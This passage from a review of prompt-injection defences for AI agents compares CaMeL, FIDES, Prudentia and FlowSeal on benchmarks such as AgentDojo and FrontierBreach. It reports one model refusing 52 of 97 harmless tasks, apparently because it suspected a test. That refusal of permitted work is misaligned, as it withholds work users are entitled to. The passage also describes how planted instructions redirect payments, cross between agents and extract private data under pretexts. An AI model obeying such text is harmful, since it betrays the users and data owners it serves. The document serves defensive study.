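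With so few tasks, each completion figure is uncertain by more than 20 points. Still, the policies stopped only a handful of attacks and kept the agent from completing almost half of the tasks it could otherwise do. Planning in advance had already stopped most attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a program written for the user's task would not normally contain.

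Two of the five successes were exceptions to this pattern. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, which let whoever wrote the file choose which tools to call. An attacker can therefore gain full control even if the planner never reads outside text.

The researchers' own agent, written in LLMbda, completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 while keeping its label checks on. Its planner may endorse specific untrusted data in the program it writes. The model declares this endorsement before reading any outside text, so a planted instruction cannot influence it. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment using the details in a file, and the attack replaced that file with a request to pay the attacker.

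With smaller models, CaMeL's protection brings a similar loss of task completion. In *CapLite* (2026), attacks on eight small models succeeded in 1,258 of 7,432 runs without a defence and in 3 of 7,432 with CaMeL. Across a larger group of 15 models, agents under attack completed 27.2% of tasks with CaMeL and 50.2% without a defence.

Tracking can increase task completion. An agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons the user's task, so a safeguard that stops the attack can also help the agent finish the task. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that Data Flow Control raised AgentDojo task success by an average of 12.7% across five models and cut attack success by 23.7%. For Kimi K2.5, which was already close to perfect, the policies blocked some safe actions.

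### Attacks that cross from one agent to another

A company may split work among several agents, with one coordinating the rest. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether CaMeL still protects such a system when every agent runs CaMeL.

In their example, a user asks the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction. The coordinating agent's program calls a quarantined model to summarise the records, then inserts the summary into a written request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats that request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the planted instruction and adds a step to email an outside address. The text lost its untrusted status when it passed between agents, even though no planner broke CaMeL's rules.

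The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. They used no security policies, so the results measure only the protection that comes from planning in advance.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
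| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL crossed between agents in this way. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, and the interpreter stops the sending agent from putting any tool result into that instruction. With this change, no attack succeeded on any model.

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points, but by only 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. The remedy lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. Fable 5's completion figures on the AgentDojo tasks are harder to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised features of a prompt injection test.

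### How many approvals tracking saves

Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents. In existing tests, a protected agent fails whenever a policy blocks a necessary call, while an unprotected agent can make any call without approval. Real products often require a person's approval before consequential calls, so they measure how many of these approval requests information flow tracking makes unnecessary.

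Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that would need approval. The study uses two measures:

- **Approval load** is the sum of v(τ) over all successfully completed tasks.
- **TCR@k** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k. TCR@0 counts only tasks completed without any approval.

The basic agent asks before every consequential call. The others ask only when a call violates a policy. Prudentia is the version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies. These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs:

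| Agent | Approval load | Completed without approval | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Basic loop with label tracking | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Over the whole benchmark, Prudentia needed about 45 fewer approvals than the basic agent, or roughly one for every eleven completed tasks instead of three for every four. The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals and FIDES needed 7.8, and FIDES also completed more tasks without approval.

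Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it can ask the user to endorse a source of data instead of approving each call. Suppose an email lists ten jobs for the agent. If the planner reads the email as untrusted text, it may need ten approvals, one for each call. If the user endorses the email instead, all ten calls go ahead after one request, but a mistaken endorsement also lets through every instruction in the email.

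On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. The user tasks were simple, such as posting a comment, and the planner never had to read untrusted text to choose its next step.

No people took part in these tests. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would approve them in every completed task. They also assumed that a call which satisfies the policies needs no approval, which is reasonable for stopping injections but not for catching the model's own mistakes. If a company wants Alex to confirm every outgoing message to catch such mistakes, tracking would not reduce the number of those approvals. Many orchestrators run tools without asking anyone, and tracking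 would add approval requests for their users.

These gains also require more computation. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.38 US cents with the basic tracking loop, 1.54 cents with FIDES and 3.86 cents with Prudentia. The difference can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster and colleagues found that a CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, while a FIDES-style design added 29.6 times, because it resends the full history to the planner at every step.

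### Misleading requests

An outsider can also obtain private data by asking for it under a pretext, without planting any instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, published in September 2026, tests this with an assistant that holds one person's private information and handles requests from others. The researchers disguised their requests as routine work, so the model did not recognise them as requests for private data.

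One defence the researchers tested was a detailed prompt that told the model to verify the requester and obtain the owner's consent. Over 105 scenarios with three runs each, the disguised requests still extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items. With FlowSeal, the researchers' own system, they extracted between 0.5% and 2.3%. FlowSeal's code intercepts every outgoing message or shared document, whether or not the model has detected private data. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate was 34.7% with another model-based defence and zero with FlowSeal.

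FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence. It did worse when the owner was willing to share, releasing only 32.7% of the private items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four prompt-based defences. This was mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

The researchers switched off parts of FlowSeal to measure what each contributed against one type of disguised request.

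| Version | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No privacy instructions for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Content checker replaced by a rule that always blocks | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Content checker replaced by a rule that always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The content checker is a separate language model that compares the outgoing text with the protected records. Without its judgement, the system either leaks almost as much as it does with no interceptor or completes no tasks. Code guarantees that the check runs, but its result depends on the model. The checker is harder to mislead than the agent because it never receives the requester's conversation.

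*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* also incorrectly states that the language model performs all policy enforcement in FIDES. In Costa and colleagues' algorithm, the loop itself runs the check before each tool call, and the model cannot skip or overrule it. FIDES's checks rely less on a model than FlowSeal's do.

The researchers did not test FIDES against their attacks. If the private records had correct reader sets, the permitted-flow policy would block the agent from sending them to anyone outside those sets, whatever the pretext. But a company that allows any release from a trusted context could still leak the data if it classed the requester's messages as trusted. FIDES also might not stop an attack in which the agent's choices reveal a fact the agent never writes down, because explicit secrecy does not cover such flows.

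### Declared labels and tracking in the same test

None of these studies tests both declared labels and enforced tracking on the same tasks. A direct comparison would use the same model, attacks and source labels, and vary only whether the agent or the tracking code labels each outgoing message.

The FlowSeal test without an interceptor comes closest to measuring an error rate for declared labels. The agent still had instructions about private data and functions for looking up protected records and requesting consent, but the model decided whether to use them. It leaked 28.4% of the private items, compared with 0.5% when code checked every outgoing call. This is consistent with the argument that a misled model will also misjudge its own messages. However, the agent did not declare a label for each message, and the test covers only one kind of attack, so the figures do not give that error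 rate.

### Whether better-trained models make tracking unnecessary

If models learn to ignore planted instructions, a company might not want to give up so many completed tasks for label checks. Recent results give this view some support. With no defence in place, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation because the strongest models already resist its standard injections. The FlowSeal researchers set prompt injection aside partly because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as a model from four months earlier.

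But AgentDojo's standard attacks date from 2024, and newer attacks work better. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against a recent model on a selection of AgentDojo's original cases. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites its attacks to get past a defence. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to zero, but the rewritten attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

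*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, gives rates for models from late 2026. PromptArmor adapted real attack methods to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and ran the models without a tracking system.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
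| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |

Across the 21 models in the original test, 34.9% of attacks succeeded. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate has a margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 points, so its true rate could be well under 1% or above 4%. PromptArmor works in AI security and presents high success rates as a strength of its benchmark, so the figures describe determined attacks rather than everyday email. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a comparable range for strong models from a separate test, the Gray Swan arena, where 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models succeeded at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model.

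Even a low attack success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 29 emails. Real attempts on one model are not independent, so the true number could be much higher or lower. Repeating the attack does not help in this way against a system that labels data correctly and blocks the forbidden call.

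A company with little at stake may still reasonably prefer a less secure defence that completes more tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a defence called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of the new attacks and completed 90% of tasks, while CaMeL let through 2.5% and completed 27.5%. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in security may amount to two attacks.

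Alex's agent can resist injection and still send Marco the sales figures by mistake, or answer a misleading request that contains no planted instruction. A policy that limits who may read the data can prevent both.

Better models also let agents complete more tasks without approval when tracking is enforced. With Prudentia and the same policies, the agent completed 42.5% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval when it used GPT-4o, and 72.7% when it used GPT-5.
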